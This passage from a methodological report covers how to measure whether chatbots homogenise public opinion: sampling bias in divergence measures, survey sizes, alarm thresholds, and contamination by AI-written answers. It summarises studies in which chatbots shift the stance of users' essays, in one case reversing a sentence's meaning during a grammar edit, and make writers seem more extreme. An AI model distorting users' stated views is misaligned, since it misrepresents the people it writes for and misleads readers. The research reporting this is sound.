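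The analyst would choose the survey questions and write several hundred neutral requests for each, in the languages that residents use. Each request would go to the chatbot in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier ones and the settings that ordinary users get. These settings can affect the answers. In Parikh's survey, 47 of 105 models showed no drop in variety when the temperature was set to zero, and 22 of the 25 whose step-by-step reasoning could be switched off gave more conventional answers with it on. A separate sample of requests that express a view would show what committed supporters and opponents read, but it shouldn't replace the neutral reference.

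Each new version of the model needs its own record of answers, collected with the same prompts and stored beside the old one. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 come from the same base model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. Bruinsma and colleagues saved the exact model identifiers and collection dates because some of the names they used, such as "GPT Chat Latest", can refer to different models over time.

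Repeating the prompts every few months would also reveal changes that a company hasn't announced, provided the analyst knows how much the results vary by chance. Parikh compared answers that 41 models gave in July 2026 with their answers in September and October, and found an average JS divergence of 0.031 bits. Chance could account for most of that, since two random halves of the same answers differed by 0.028 bits.

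## How many people must be surveyed, and where should an alarm be set?

Two surveys of the same city will give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind. This sampling error makes distances look larger than they are, by an amount that depends on the sample size, and it can hide a real change if the survey is too small. Anyone setting an alarm has to allow for both effects.

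### Small samples exaggerate distance

Suppose a city's opinion distribution matches the model's exactly, so the true KL is zero. A survey of 500 residents will still miss the true percentages slightly. KL can't be negative, so errors in either direction raise the estimate instead of cancelling out.

Putting the survey's percentages straight into the formula gives a plug-in estimate. With k possible answers, n randomly chosen respondents and a fixed model distribution, the plug-in estimate of KL(city, model) is too high on average by about:

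(k − 1) / (2n)

The excess is about the same when the true distance isn't zero. For five answers, it is 0.004 with 500 respondents and 0.001 with 2,000 (in natural logarithms, as in the tram example). Quadrupling the sample from 500 to 2,000 therefore makes the city seem 0.003 closer to the model. In the tram example, KL(city, model) starts at 0.473 and at first falls by about 0.009 for every 1% of residents who follow the model. The error is therefore as large as the effect of about 0.3% of residents following the model, which is too small to matter much.

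The excess matters far more for text. Suppose an analyst compares the words residents write with the words the model writes, using a vocabulary of 10,000. By the same formula, a sample of 50,000 words gives an excess of 0.1, and a sample of 500,000 gives 0.01. The apparent fall of 0.09 is as large as the real fall in the tram example when 10% of residents follow the model. The formula is only approximate when many words are rare, but the error is in the same direction. Later samples of text are often larger than earlier ones, and the difference in size alone will look like convergence.

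The sizes of the groups matter too, even if the total stays the same. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, split Twitter users into groups at random, so that any difference in how the groups used a word was due to chance. The estimated distance was larger for a 90–10 split than for a 50–50 split. A monitor that compared chatbot users with everyone else would have the same problem. In a survey of 1,000 people with five possible answers, the excess KL between the groups is about 0.022 if 100 of them use chatbots and 0.008 if 500 do. Users and non-users would seem to converge just because more people had started using chatbots.

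For a survey question, the analyst can subtract the expected excess from the estimated distance. Green and colleagues do something similar for the squared straight-line distance between two sets of estimates, by subtracting the variance of each difference. A corrected distance must sometimes be negative for the errors to average out. The chance that two residents differ is easier to correct. Its plug-in estimate is slightly too low because it allows people to be paired with themselves, and multiplying it by n/(n − 1) removes this bias completely for a simple random sample.

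### How this error distorted the history of political speech

*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) found a severe case of this problem when measuring how differently Republicans and Democrats spoke in Congress between 1873 and 2016. The data contained 508,352 distinct two-word phrases, used 287 million times in total. The paper's measure is the average probability that a neutral observer would assign to a speaker's true party after hearing a single phrase. A value of 0.5 means the parties speak identically.

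The plug-in estimates suggested that language had been much more partisan in the past and that the recent rise was small by comparison. But members say many phrases only a few times in a session. If two Republicans happen to mention a particular creek and no Democrat does, the phrase looks Republican. To measure this error, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned parties to speakers at random and repeated the calculation. The result should have been 0.5 in every session, but it was far higher, and it rose and fell with the estimates from the real data. The size of the error depended on how much members had spoken in each session, and it varied enough to hide any changes in partisanship. Some of the error remained even after the researchers discarded the rarest 99% of phrases.

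They corrected the error in two ways. In the first, they judged each speaker's phrases only by how everyone else used them, so a member's pet phrase couldn't count as evidence about that member's own party. The second method, which they prefer, assumes that the parties use a phrase equally often unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Correcting the error reversed the historical conclusion. With the second method, the probability that an observer would assign to the speaker's true party after a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–75 and still only 57% in 1989–90, but it reached 73% by 2007–09.

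*Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün, 2022) reached a similar result for 1981 to 2017 with a model that places speakers on a scale without using their party. It found that the difference between the parties was small before the 1990s, then rose rapidly to a peak around 2010. The paper used speech data that Gentzkow and colleagues had compiled, so the agreement between the results supports the method more than the data.

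Anyone monitoring text for convergence could also use the random check by shuffling the labels "before" and "after" among the documents, keeping each group the same size, and recalculating the distance many times. The average distance across these shuffles is due to sampling error.

### Why five answers are easier than thousands of words

When the analyst has only samples from both the city and the model, no method of estimating KL can guarantee a small error for every pair of distributions, however large the samples are. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, and it holds even when there are only two possible answers.

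Suppose a city is evenly split between "yes" and "no", and a chatbot almost always answers "no". If it answers "yes" once in a million responses, KL(city, model) is 6.2. If it answers "yes" once in a billion, KL is 9.7. An analyst who collects 1,000 responses will almost certainly see no "yes" in either case, so they can't tell which figure is right.

The guarantee becomes possible if the analyst can set a limit on how many times more common any answer is in the city than in the model's responses. In the tram example this ratio is never above 4. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2016) shows that Hellinger distance needs no such limit. As the number of possible answers, k, grows, the samples from the city and the model only have to grow somewhat faster than k/ln k.

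Even in an ordinary survey, the plug-in KL(city, model) can be infinite because the model's sample misses a rare answer. If a model gives an answer 1% of the time, 300 requests have about a 5% chance of missing it. Bu and colleagues avoid infinite estimates by adding a small constant, such as one response, to the model's count for every answer, but the result then depends partly on the constant chosen.

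A monitor might only need to test whether two distributions differ, not estimate the distance between them. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) shows how the required sample grows with k, the number of possible answers. If the analyst knows one distribution exactly, testing whether a population matches it or is at least a certain Hellinger distance away takes a sample on the order of √k. No finite sample is enough for the equivalent KL test, because an answer too rare to appear in the sample could still make KL large.

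It is often more useful for a monitor to test whether two distributions of opinion are close or far apart than whether they are equal, because public opinion always shifts a little and a large enough survey will detect trivial changes. Testing for closeness takes a sample on the order of k/log k if the analyst defines "close" by KL or Hellinger distance. Daskalakis and colleagues found that a stricter definition, based on the chi-squared divergence, reduces the required sample to the order of √k, but only if one distribution is known exactly. If both come from samples, the requirement is again on the order of k/log k.

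For five answers, √k is 2.2 and k/ln k is 3.1, so the harder question requires only slightly more data. For 500,000 phrases, the figures are about 700 and 38,000. These are rates of growth, and the actual sample sizes also depend on constants and on how small a difference one wants to detect. The theory therefore matters a great deal for monitoring text, but little for a survey with five options. Han and colleagues note that when the number of answers is fixed and the samples are large, the plug-in approach is about as good as any other.

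### How many people would reveal a drift?

For case A of the tram example, the first step in working out the sample size is to compare the model distribution with the baseline (an even split), using the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (model's share − baseline share)² / baseline share = 1.075

When a fraction s of residents follow the model, the KL divergence between the new opinion distribution and the baseline is about s² × 1.075/2. For s = 0.1, this is about 0.005. The main difficulty is that the divergence depends on the square of s, so if half as many residents follow the model, about four times as many people must be surveyed to detect the change.

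Researchers often aim for a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The chance of detecting a real change is called the test's power. For a test of whether any of the five shares has changed, the requirement is:

n × s² × 1.075 = 11.9

At s = 0.1, that takes about 1,110 people if the analyst knows the baseline exactly. If the baseline also comes from a survey, each survey needs about 2,220 people because both contain sampling error.

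A test only for movement toward the model needs fewer people. The analyst scores each respondent's answer by dividing the model's share for that answer by the baseline share. "Neither" scores 3, "support" scores 1, "oppose" scores 0.5, and each of the strong answers scores 0.25. The average score is 1 at the baseline and 2.075 if everyone has followed the model. It rises linearly with the share of people who have followed the model, so an average of 1.1075 suggests that 10% have. Detecting this rise takes about 575 people if the baseline is known. The table gives approximate sample sizes for both tests in case A.

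| Adoption share | Any change, known baseline | Any change, each of two surveys | Toward the model, known baseline | Toward the model, each of two surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 280 | 560 | 140 | 290 |
| 10% | 1,110 | 2,220 | 575 | 1,150 |
| 5% | 4,440 | 8,880 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 1% | 111,000 | 222,000 | 57,500 | 115,000 |

An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 or 2,000 people could therefore detect the effect of a chatbot that had persuaded 10% of the city, but not one that had persuaded 1%, even though 1% could decide a close referendum.

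Tracking KL(city, model) works nearly as well as tracking the scores. With a known baseline, a survey of about 680 people is enough to detect the fall in KL when 10% of residents follow the model. Both methods could miss a movement in some other direction, such as a backlash against the model's view, unless the analyst also tests for that.

If all the followers choose "neither", as in case B, 10% adoption moves opinion further, and the test for any change needs only about 300 people. The scores still detect this movement, but the adoption share estimated from them is about 19% instead of 10%, because they are calculated as if followers were divided in the model's proportions.

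Estimates of spread among users also have sampling error. In the road-charge city, surveying 1,000 people would give an estimate of 68% for the chance that two residents differ, give or take about 2.3 percentage points. An adoption rate of 10% would raise that chance to 71%, and detecting the rise would take two surveys of about 2,000 people each.

A survey can detect a smaller drift by asking more questions. If it asked 20 questions like the one about the tram, and their sampling errors were unrelated, combining the scores would reduce the sample needed for 1% adoption from 57,500 to about 2,900. The actual reduction would be smaller because people's views on different issues are related. The estimate also depends on the chatbot having a similar influence on the answers to every question.

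The analyst can also look only at people who use the chatbot. If a third of residents use it and 10% of all residents have followed it, the adoption share among users is 30%. The test for any change then needs only about 120 users, which would take a survey of 370 people. But the analyst would have to know what users thought beforehand, which may differ from what the whole city thought.

### Adjusting for how surveys work

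These sample sizes assume that every resident is equally likely to take part and answers independently, without using a chatbot. In practice, pollsters give more weight to people from groups that rarely respond, and some interview several people in the same neighbourhood. Both practices usually increase the variance of the estimates by a factor called the design effect, and the required sample grows by the same factor.

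If half the respondents count three times as much as the other half, the design effect is 1.25. If interviewers talk to 20 people in each neighbourhood they visit, a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' answers gives a design effect of 1.95. With a design effect of 1.5, the number of people needed in the tram example rises from 1,110 to about 1,670, and the 2,220 rises to 3,330.

Ignoring the design effect also causes false alarms. With five answer options and a design effect of 1.5, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one about 18% of the time. When each author has written many documents, Green and colleagues recommend standard errors that allow for clustering, or a test that randomly shuffles whole clusters instead of single documents.

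Interviewing the same people twice can reduce the sample needed, because much of the difference between two surveys comes from asking different people. Suppose 60% of people stick to their earlier answer and the other 40% answer as if they were new respondents. A test that accounts for the pairing would then need about 890 people in each survey instead of 2,220. But some people drop out between surveys, and answering questions about the tram may prompt others to ask a chatbot about it.

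### When the model already agrees with the public

The required sample size depends on how far the model's shares are from the public's at the start. If every gap were half as large, χ² would be a quarter as large, and detecting 10% adoption with a known baseline would take 4,440 people instead of 1,110.

If the model's distribution of answers matched the public's exactly, χ² would be zero. Even if half the city then adopted the chatbot's answers, in the same proportions as the model gives them, the opinion distribution would stay the same, and no survey, however large, could detect the model's influence from the percentages.

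Case B would still be detectable. Suppose 60% of residents already answer "neither", the same share as the model, and another 10% of all residents consult it and adopt its most common answer. Detecting this change takes a survey of about 1,800 people. The change increases the distance to the model, so a test that only looked for a falling distance would miss it.

An analyst should therefore choose questions on which the model and the public clearly disagree at the start. But if the analyst surveys the public on 100 questions and keeps the ten with the largest gaps, some of those gaps will be large partly by chance and will tend to shrink in the next survey even if nothing has changed. To avoid this, the analyst can use half of the first survey's respondents to choose the questions and the other half to measure the baseline.

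### Rules of thumb for an alarm

Companies already monitor changes in distributions, and many of them use the population stability index (PSI). Lenders, for example, use it to check whether recent loan applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit-scoring model. PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions:

PSI(P, Q) = KL(P, Q) + KL(Q, P) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

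*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) reports that industry usually treats a PSI below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as a significant change that requires action. These limits are conventions, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) gives different ones, treating a PSI below 0.02 as a sign of a stable population and one above 0.10 as a significant change.

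Both sets of limits would be too high for a monitor of public opinion. In case A of the tram example, the PSI between the old and new opinion distributions is 0.010 when 10% of residents have followed the model. About 14% would have to follow it for PSI to reach 0.02, a third for 0.1, and more than half for 0.25. A lender can perhaps ignore a PSI of 0.010, but it would matter politically if a tenth of voters took their answer from one chatbot.

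Ba also offers a scale for KL, on which values below 0.01 are negligible. On that scale, 10% adoption would count as negligible too.

### Thresholds based on sampling error

A better threshold depends on the size of the surveys. Ba builds on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who worked out how large PSI is likely to be by chance. For surveys of n and m people, the threshold is:

PSI threshold = (1/n + 1/m) × critical value

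The critical value comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the number of answer options and the acceptable false-alarm rate. For five options and a 5% rate, it is 9.49. With 1,000 people in each survey, the threshold is therefore 0.019.

For small changes, PSI is about 8 times the squared Hellinger distance and 8 times the JS divergence in natural logarithms. A threshold for one measure can therefore be converted into a threshold for either of the others, and the choice of measure makes little difference to what the monitor detects. The next table applies Ba's formula to five answers. Its last column gives a rough estimate of the adoption share in case A that each pair of surveys would have an 80% chance of detecting.

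| People in each survey | PSI threshold | Equivalent Hellinger distance | Detectable adoption share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.15 | About 50% |
| 500 | 0.038 | 0.07 | About 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.05 | About 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.015 | About 5% |

The conventional alarm limit of 0.1 for the population stability index (PSI) is too low for small surveys and too high for large ones. With 100 people in each survey, PSI would exceed 0.1 about 29% of the time even if opinions had not changed. With 1,000 in each, PSI would almost never exceed 0.1 by chance, but the monitor would miss most real changes.

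The threshold of 0.019 is better, but it isn't a sensitive test of 10% adoption. With 1,000 people in each survey, sampling error adds about 0.008 to PSI on average, so a true value of 0.010 produces a typical reading of 0.018. That is just below the threshold, and the chance of an alarm is about 40%. If there is no alarm, an analyst should report how large a change the survey could have detected, and shouldn't conclude that opinion has stayed the same.

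An analyst who treats last year's survey as exact will omit the formula's 1/n term for that survey's sampling error. Ba calculates that with two surveys of the same size and five possible answers, this mistake raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%, and simulations gave almost the same figure. The formula is unreliable when some answers are rare, so Ba recommends an exact or simulated test when any answer is expected from fewer than five people.

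Sudjianto and Burakov instead suggest dividing PSI by its standard error and treating the result as a draw from a normal distribution. Ba's mathematics shows why this fails when there has been no change. As the true difference approaches zero, so does the standard error, and the ratio is no longer approximately normal. With five possible answers and two surveys of an unchanged population, their formula would indicate a change at the usual 5% level about 43% of the time.

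An analyst can use sampling theory to identify changes that are too large to be chance, but not to decide which ones matter. With a million respondents, even a trivial change would set off an alarm. Ba therefore recommends reporting every alarm with the estimated size of the change and the answers responsible for it. In the tram example, an alarm caused by a rise in "neither" would be more consistent with drift toward the model than one caused by a rise in "strongly oppose".

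### Many questions and repeated checks

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one question checked once. If a survey contains K unrelated questions and opinion hasn't changed on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᴷ. For 20 questions this is 64%, and for 100 it is over 99%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of questions, so that each of 20 questions is tested at 0.25%. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. Ba prefers the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of alarms that are false. The analyst calculates a p-value for each question, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the change observed, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The analyst then compares the smallest with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third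 with 0.75% and so on, finds the last p-value that is below its threshold, and raises an alarm for that question and all those before it.

Suppose the three smallest p-values out of 20 are 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.6%, and the rest are above 5%. The procedure raises an alarm for all three questions, whereas dividing the 5% by 20 would raise only one. Ba's version assumes that the tests are independent, which isn't quite true if the same people answer every question, since someone who opposes the tram may also oppose the road charge. To detect a general drift toward the model, it may be better to combine all the questions into one score and test that once.

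Checking repeatedly creates the same problem. Twelve independent monthly checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Each check needs a rate of about 0.4% to keep the yearly chance near 5%. With five answers and 1,000 people in each survey, that raises the PSI threshold from 0.019 to about 0.031, and keeping the power at 80% takes about 60% more people.

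In practice the monthly checks wouldn't be independent, because each would compare a new survey with the same baseline. If the baseline survey happened to include too few people who answer "neither", every later survey would seem to show a move toward the chatbot's most common answer. An analyst might take several alarms in a row as confirmation when they all came from one unlucky sample.

It is therefore worth surveying more people for the baseline, because it is collected only once but used in every comparison. With a baseline survey of 10,000 people, each later survey would need about 1,250 people to detect 10% adoption, instead of 2,220.

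## Do survey answers and texts still show what people think?

The sample sizes worked out so far assume that residents answer the survey themselves. If some of them paste the questions into a chatbot and submit its replies, the results will include opinions that those residents may not hold. Letters, posts and reviews that people write with a chatbot's help raise the same problem.

A monitor can only measure expressed opinions, meaning the survey answers people give and the texts they send under their own names. Worries about homogenisation are mostly about held opinions, meaning what people believe. The two have never matched perfectly, because people can be careless, polite or nervous about what an interviewer will think. But a chatbot can shift what many people express in the same direction at once. Suppose a woman who opposes the tram asks a chatbot for a letter to the council, receives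 a balanced one and sends it. Anyone sorting the council's letters would count her under "neither", although she still opposes the tram.

### Essays that turn neutral

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 were light users, who had the chatbot write less than 40% of their text, if any. The other 27 were heavy users.

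Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This difference is relative, so the proportions could be 51% and 30%, for example. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI.

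Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI-generated essays fail to convey what the users thought. That may be true, but they didn't ask participants for their view of money and happiness before the writing began, so there is no record of their earlier opinions to compare the essays with. Although access to the chatbot was random, participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view may have been the most willing to let a chatbot answer for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem.

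Their next test, which removed the element of choice, used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after getting feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They compared the results using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists.

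The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction, to a region where none of the students' essays had been. In the paper's examples, the essays became more favourable to self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to edit the essay for grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite.

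The size of the shift depended heavily on the request. When the models received only a draft and were asked to revise it for grammar, the average shift was tiny, at 0.010 to 0.013 on the paper's scale. For Gemini and GPT-5 mini, the shift was about three times as large when they also received the expert's feedback, which covered content as well as language. The paper also reports large shifts from "minimal" edits, but the instruction for these was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, not to make small changes.

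### Did style converge without meaning?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. Zhivar Sourati, who also led the opinion paper on homogenisation, led this study of more than 880,000 texts, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes writing styles as becoming more similar "without changing the overall meaning".

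Most of the texts were Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers, dating from 2018 onwards. For each month, the researchers calculated how much the texts differed in complexity, using measures such as the richness of the vocabulary. These differences shrank in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to polish texts that people had written earlier. Where this significantly reduced the variance in complexity, the reduction was between 21% and 50%. (In one case, Llama 3 correcting the grammar of scientific abstracts, the variance rose.)

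The finding about meaning comes only from the polished versions of about 10,000 texts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average. The researchers tracked complexity, not meaning, in the full collection of 880,000 texts.

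The two papers mostly measured different things. In the happiness experiment, the chatbot wrote much of each heavy user's essay, often without a finished draft whose meaning it could preserve. Sourati and colleagues gave the models finished texts to polish. The most similar condition in the paper with the happiness experiment was grammar edits without feedback, and there the meaning of the essays barely changed either. Chatbots seem to be much better at preserving a view someone has already written down than at guessing an unwritten one.

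However, a high similarity between each text and its rewrite doesn't rule out convergence. Suppose 100 residents write letters about the tram, with 20 expressing each of the five answers, and a chatbot polishes them all. It keeps the stance of 96 letters and makes the other four neutral. The share of letters expressing "neither" rises from 20% to 24%, the same rise as in case A of the tram example when 10% of residents have taken their opinion from the model. Embeddings could easily miss the change in those four letters, because arguments for and against a tram share most of their subject matter.

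Sourati and colleagues found a political shift of this kind in their own data. They trained programs to predict the party of 710 members of Congress from their speeches, then applied the programs to versions of the speeches that a language model had rewritten. The programs were less accurate on the rewritten versions and labelled many more Republicans as Democrats. A monitor that inferred opinions from wording would have recorded a move to the left, even though no politician had changed party.

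Abdulhai and colleagues used JS divergence to compare how often each word appeared before and after revision. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48. Replacing "cars" with "vehicles" throughout an essay would raise this score, while deleting a single "not" would hardly affect it, even if that reversed the conclusion. JS divergence between word counts is therefore a reasonable way to measure convergence of style, but to monitor opinions, a person or a program has to judge the stance of each text first.

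### Why AI can also make people sound more extreme

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did ask people for their views first. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political proposals by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the first paragraph, and the writer could edit it. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes. Every writer had paragraphs written with and without AI, so the comparison doesn't depend on who chooses to use AI.

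With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes, partly because AI had a larger effect on the impression made by weaker paragraphs than by stronger ones. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained less than 3.

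Letting writers edit the AI's paragraph did little to prevent this. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. When Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, neither figure changed significantly.

It's unclear, though, which paragraph misrepresents the writer. When writers preferred the AI's version, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better than their own. Some people may understate their views because they find writing difficult. But most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. The rating they gave at the start is probably the best record of what they believed, because no chatbot had altered it.

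These results differ from the neutral essays about money, probably because the chatbots received different information. Röttger and colleagues always told the chatbot the writer's position and asked it to express that position. In the happiness experiment, people could ask for an essay without revealing any view. The distortion was smaller when the British writers supplied more of their own work. Across 20 attributes that readers scored from 0 to 100, the distortion averaged 10.5 points when the AI received only the rating and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph.

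The two effects would shift a monitor's results in opposite directions. If a resident who mildly opposes the tram asks the model for "an essay about the tram", his text may be counted as "neither", so texts may drift toward the model distribution without anyone changing their mind. If he asks for a letter opposing the tram, his text may be counted as "strongly oppose", and enough such letters could hide a real drift in the other direction.

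### When a chatbot answers the survey

In surveys, AI-written answers can imitate drift exactly. If a fraction c of respondents submit the model's answer instead of their own, the survey will show:

observed share = (1 − c) × share who hold the opinion + c × model's share

The calculation is the same as for case A, with c in place of the adoption share. If 10% of respondents have the chatbot answer the tram question for them, "neither" rises from 20% to 24%, just as it would if the chatbot had persuaded 10% of the city. Surveying more people wouldn't distinguish the two situations, because the expected percentages are identical. If the chatbot gives all these respondents the same answer, the result is case B.

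AI-written answers appear to have become more common since ChatGPT's release. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, used GPT-3.5 to look for them in open-ended answers to seven online surveys. It flagged an average of 6% of answers in four surveys from 2021, presumably all by mistake, and 31% in three from 2023 and 2024. But the size of the rise is very uncertain. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the answers from 2021, and in one later survey it flagged 62%, compared with GPT-3.5's 18%. A stricter method, which looked for close matches with answers that language models had written in advance, found a rise from 0.2% to only 2%.

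Other estimates vary even more, partly because they count different things. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report that 34% of survey participants said they had used AI to help with open-ended questions. They also found that AI-written answers were more positive and more alike than human ones. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded how 250 respondents typed and pasted. They suspected AI use by fewer than 10% of participants from Prolific, a research recruitment platform, and by more than 80% of those from one group on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

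*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of their 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies on Prolific. About 68% of these users had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 1% of submissions involved its use, and that share did not detectably rise in more than three years. 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

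In the tram example, 1% would raise "neither" by only 0.4 points. But the true figure could be higher, because most of the participants also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. Closed questions are also affected. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved attitudes or other personal matters.

AI agents that can complete a whole survey by themselves are a separate risk. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used tests to catch them, such as instructions that only a machine would see. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. If all those failures were AI answers, and they split the way the model's answers do,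 moving the tram survey from Prolific to Mechanical Turk would raise "neither" from 22% to 36%.

The researchers also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The researchers conclude that AI answers can shift a survey's results. Another possible explanation is that people who use an agent to complete their surveys really think it's acceptable. Removing them would then remove a genuine opinion along with the fake answers.

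Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings about AI contamination of surveys are overstated and mix up distinct risks. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. The 1% figure supports their argument, but only for Prolific. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are more worried, because readers can't tell from the results that some answers have no connection to anyone's experience. For example, an agent can write fluently about a shampoo it has never used.

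For a monitor, a constant share of AI-written answers would do little harm, because it would dilute every survey equally. A changing share would look like drift. This makes it risky to compare an online survey from 2021, when the share was close to zero, with one from 2026. An analyst who knew the share could reverse the calculation:

share who hold the opinion = (observed share − c × model's share) ÷ (1 − c)

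With an observed 24% for "neither", a c of 10% and a model share of 60%, this gives the correct 20%. But if the estimate of c is off by two percentage points, the estimated adoption share will also be off by about two points.

Filtering out AI-written answers is unreliable. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six detectors on three surveys. Given one human answer and one written entirely by AI, the best detector for each survey identified the AI answer 81% to 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to between 64% and 74% when AI had revised a person's own answer. The detectors work only on text, so they can't check tick-box questions. A better check for those is to ask a smaller sample in person and see whether the online results differ, after adjusting for differences between the two groups.

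### Closed questions, open answers, posts and chat logs

No single source records what opinions people hold, how AI influences the way they express them, and the conversations that might have changed them. The table compares four sources that a monitor could use.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed survey questions | The share giving each answer, in a form that is comparable across years | Whether the respondent or a chatbot chose the answer | People who don't take surveys |
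| Open survey answers | People's reasons and the considerations they mention | Which ideas came from the respondent | People who skip questions that require writing |
| Public posts | What people publish and others read, including before chatbots | Whether the author believes it | People who rarely or never post |
| Chat logs | What a user asked and what the model replied | What the user believed before and afterwards | Non-users, and users who don't share their logs |

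Closed questions come closest to measuring an opinion distribution, and they leave the least room for a chatbot to reword what someone thinks. Open questions are more vulnerable, especially optional ones. When Wang and colleagues had an AI agent imitate respondents to a survey on mental health, it typically answered 10 of the open questions, while real people answered 2. An analyst who counted answers instead of respondents would therefore give an agent five times as much weight as a person.

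Public posts provide a record from before ChatGPT's release, but the people who write them are unusual. In the study of 880,000 texts, the writers were mostly amateur storytellers, local news contributors and computer scientists. Posts matter even when they differ from what their writers believe, because other people read them. In a follow-up by Röttger and colleagues, AI-written paragraphs changed readers' views slightly more than human-written ones did, so a position that began as a chatbot's wording could become a reader's opinion.

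Of the four sources, only chat logs record what the model told people. But they are poor evidence of what users think, because a message may contain a pasted survey question or a request to argue for an assigned side. This problem also affects research that looks for converging opinions in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

With people's permission, a monitor could match their survey answers to their chat histories, as Sehgal and colleagues did. It could then distinguish a resident who discussed the tram with a chatbot in March and changed her answer in April from one who pasted the survey question into a chatbot while answering. But many people would refuse. Of the 767 weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories to an earlier study, only 425 shared their Prolific records.

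## What baseline would separate the model's influence from other causes?

Suppose an analyst has accounted for sampling error and AI-written answers, and finds that opinion on the tram is a third closer to the chatbot's than it was last year. The chatbot may have persuaded people, but the gap could also have narrowed because the developer trained a new version on what residents were writing, or because a news story changed people's minds. The smaller distance is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't show that the chatbot caused the change.

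The baseline is the distribution of opinions the city would have had without the chatbot. The chatbot's influence is the difference between this baseline and the distribution measured in the survey. Nobody can observe the baseline, because the city does have the chatbot, so the analyst has to estimate it from other evidence.

### Models also learn from people

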